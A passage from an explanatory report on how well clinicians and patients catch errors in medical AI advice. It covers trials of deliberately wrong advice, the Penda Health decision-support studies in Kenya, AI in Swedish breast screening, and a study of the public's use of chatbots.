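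Clinicians' own skills may also decline as they use AI. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel called adenomas. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months before their centres introduced AI detection, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so this is at most an early warning. If the effect is real, doctors who have to take over when the program fails will be worse at working without it than they were before it was introduced.

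### Trials of deliberately wrong advice

In the best-known trial of wrong AI advice, from 2023, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 clinicians descriptions of hospital patients. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect the clinicians from following the AI's wrong advice.

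Later work has not found much more benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a picture of what had influenced the prediction raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. One reason may be that such pictures are approximations made after the prediction. Sánchez notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output, so a persuasive picture may raise trust without helping the doctor judge whether the prediction is correct.

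Training clinicians is another common proposal. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with access to a language model. For half of the physicians, the model's suggestions in three of the cases contained serious, deliberately inserted errors, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The course evidently did not fully protect them from the errors. It may have helped, but the trial could not test this because it had no untrained group for comparison.

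Clinicians can do worse with wrong advice from a system than with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with incorrect recommendations than without any. Less experienced doctors seem to be affected most, for better or worse. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased output removed much of that gain.

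Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. A wrong diagnosis can therefore also mislead a doctor giving a second opinion, if that doctor hears it before examining the patient.

People checking the output can also fail by rejecting good advice. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why physicians gained so little from the model. But a final decision-maker who is less accurate than the system and can't tell when to accept its advice will reject correct answers along with wrong ones.

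### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

These experiments used invented cases or test sets. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied real patients at 16 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. The staff are mainly clinical officers, who are licensed to diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. Between July and September 2024, they could press a button to send their notes on a patient to GPT-4o and get comments back. A panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 of these consultations.

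The panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of the consultations. The clinical officers did not act on 48 of these, but adopted 25 fully and 42 partly, so 67 (58%) reached the final notes. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result. The advice fully or partly removed a risk in 118 consultations, which Agweyu and colleagues put at 22% of the cases where it could have helped. On these figures, harmful advice was much more likely than helpful advice to have an effect.

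That comparison probably makes the clinical officers look more credulous than they were. Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the 37 recommendations that the panel had called major safety concerns and found that most were omissions. For example, the model had endorsed a wrong treatment that was already in the officer's notes. An officer who kept that treatment counts as having adopted harmful advice, even though the officer had chosen it first. One reviewer had contributed ten of the 37.

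These endorsements are still failures of redundancy, because the two channels agreed on a mistake. The officers wrote their own assessments before seeing the model's, which met one of the conditions above. But the model's only input was what the officers had written. If an officer did not examine a child's abdomen, the model had no finding that could point to appendicitis.

Where the officers did have separate knowledge, some of the model's mistakes should have been easy to spot. It once read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the officer had meant "fair general condition". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, though that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

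The officers' own decisions could also put patients at risk. The panel had safety concerns about 547 of the initial notes (37%), and in 362 consultations the officer kept to a potentially harmful plan even though the model had given helpful advice. It is therefore not obvious whether officers should check the model or the reverse.

### The trial that followed

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) explains that Penda wanted the tool to intervene at important moments without wearing staff out with alerts. The new version read the notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested it in a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The main outcome was treatment failure within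 14 days, which included emergency care, missed diagnoses and return visits for unresolved symptoms.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. The adjustment probably reverses the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients whose officer had the tool and 401 whose officer did not.

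The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It was even less able to detect rare harm. Reviewers attributed none of the serious adverse events to the tool, but by the 3/n rule given earlier, zero events among 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,600, which is far above any plausible rate of harm from momentary hardware faults.

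In a separate review of 1,000 red alerts, physicians judged 918 of the outputs mostly or definitely safe and 42 unsafe to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the physicians considered their decision to follow it or not unjustified in 716 cases. The officers must have followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of those 716 cases, since they ignored it altogether in only 232. In many of them, they may have followed only part of advice that was sound.

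Even so, officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But the rate of treatment failure among their patients did not measurably differ, perhaps because most patients in primary care recover whether or not the plan is appropriate.

### Two readers in breast screening

Breast screening has used human redundancy for decades. In Germany and many other countries, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus meeting or a third person may settle difficult cases, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes. This meets the conditions above well because both radiologists see the original images and neither needs to know the other's opinion.

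AI can join this arrangement in different ways. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* summarises the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI acted as a third reader. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it could not influence their readings. Any image with a high enough AI score went to the consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had selected it.

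The larger MASAI trial, also in Sweden, used AI to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read images scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results for nearly 106,000 women. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

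| | AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with the program was 0.88 times the rate with ordinary double reading (95% interval, 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's goal of showing that the rate was no more than 20% higher. Sánchez reports that the number of readings fell by 44%. For most women, a program and one radiologist replaced two radiologists without a measurable loss. This is the best evidence so far that a machine can serve as one member of a human-machine pair.

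The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. By ecancer's counts, screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other (338 against 262), but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Finding the additional cancers early may save lives, but some may never have harmed the woman. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or such overdiagnosis.

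A malfunction would also affect the two arrangements differently. Suppose a momentary fault lowers the score of a mammogram with a visible cancer from 10 to 3. In ScreenTrustCAD's arrangement, both radiologists would still read the image, unaware of the fault. In MASAI's, the same fault would cancel the second reading and might also remove the mark that would have drawn the remaining radiologist's attention to the cancer. Such faults seem to be so rare that they would hardly affect MASAI's results, and the savings in radiologists' time may well be worth the risk. A clinic could reduce the risk cheaply by calculating each score on two servers before deciding to skip the second reading.

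### Patients who consult a model alone

Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at home is usually the only check on the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people do in this position. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of everyday medical situations and asked them which service they needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and which conditions they had considered. Participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or were in a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites.

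When the researchers gave the situations directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right service in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a service and were worse at naming conditions.

Much of the loss came from users giving the models incomplete information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, and many users then left it out of their answers.

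Users did little to filter the models' advice. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those users finally listed, so picking from the suggestions at random would have worked almost as well. A few users did better. Some steered the conversation away from the model's mistakes, and one withheld a symptom to see whether the model's suggestions would fit it. This kept some information separate for checking the answer, as a good second channel should. Two others trusted the model partly because of its manner, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident".

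Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and current models may ask better questions. A chatbot with access to someone's medical records would also depend less on what that person remembers to mention. But the user would still have to judge the answer, and would have fewer facts to check it against if the chatbot knew more about their history than they did. Tests on simulated patients may not show whether such assistants would help real users. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did.

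### Whether people notice a malfunction

In all of these studies, the researchers either wrote the wrong answers themselves or counted the mistakes the models made. None of the studies put a fault into a running system to see whether doctors or patients would notice. The results apply to faults only to the extent that a corrupted answer resembles an ordinary wrong one.

Two of the studies had real malfunctions. During Bean and colleagues' experiment, some models stopped replying, and the researchers had to replace 98 participants. In the Kenyan trial, a configuration error temporarily gave some officers in the control group access to the tool, causing 45 protocol breaches. Both problems were easy to recognise, because a reply was missing or a feature appeared where it should not have been. Neither shows whether someone would recognise a fluent answer corrupted by a fault. Bean and colleagues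 had good reason to replace the participants, but doing so removed the malfunction from the results.

The complaints about Claude showed that thousands of people using the same service can detect a problem that no individual could be sure of. A single user has much less evidence. In Bean and colleagues' study, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither saw the other's answer, and even someone who had seen both could not have said whether the difference came from the wording, the model's random choice of words or a fault.

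Whether people can notice an error depends mainly on what else they know. In the earlier example of a corrupted dose, a parent who reads the leaflet in the paracetamol box will see that 600 mg is too much for a child weighing 12 kg, but a parent who asked the chatbot because the leaflet was lost has nothing to compare the answer with.

An experiment could measure this directly. Researchers could inject faults into a model, keep the answers that were fluent but wrong, and show them to one group of participants while another saw answers from the same model without the faults. They could then record who became suspicious, asked again or looked elsewhere. The cases would have to be invented, as in Bean and colleagues' study, because nobody should give real patients corrupted advice. Participants would also need to see many correct answers first, because people who have used a chatbot for months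 without trouble may examine its answers less closely than volunteers who expect a mistake in every third case.
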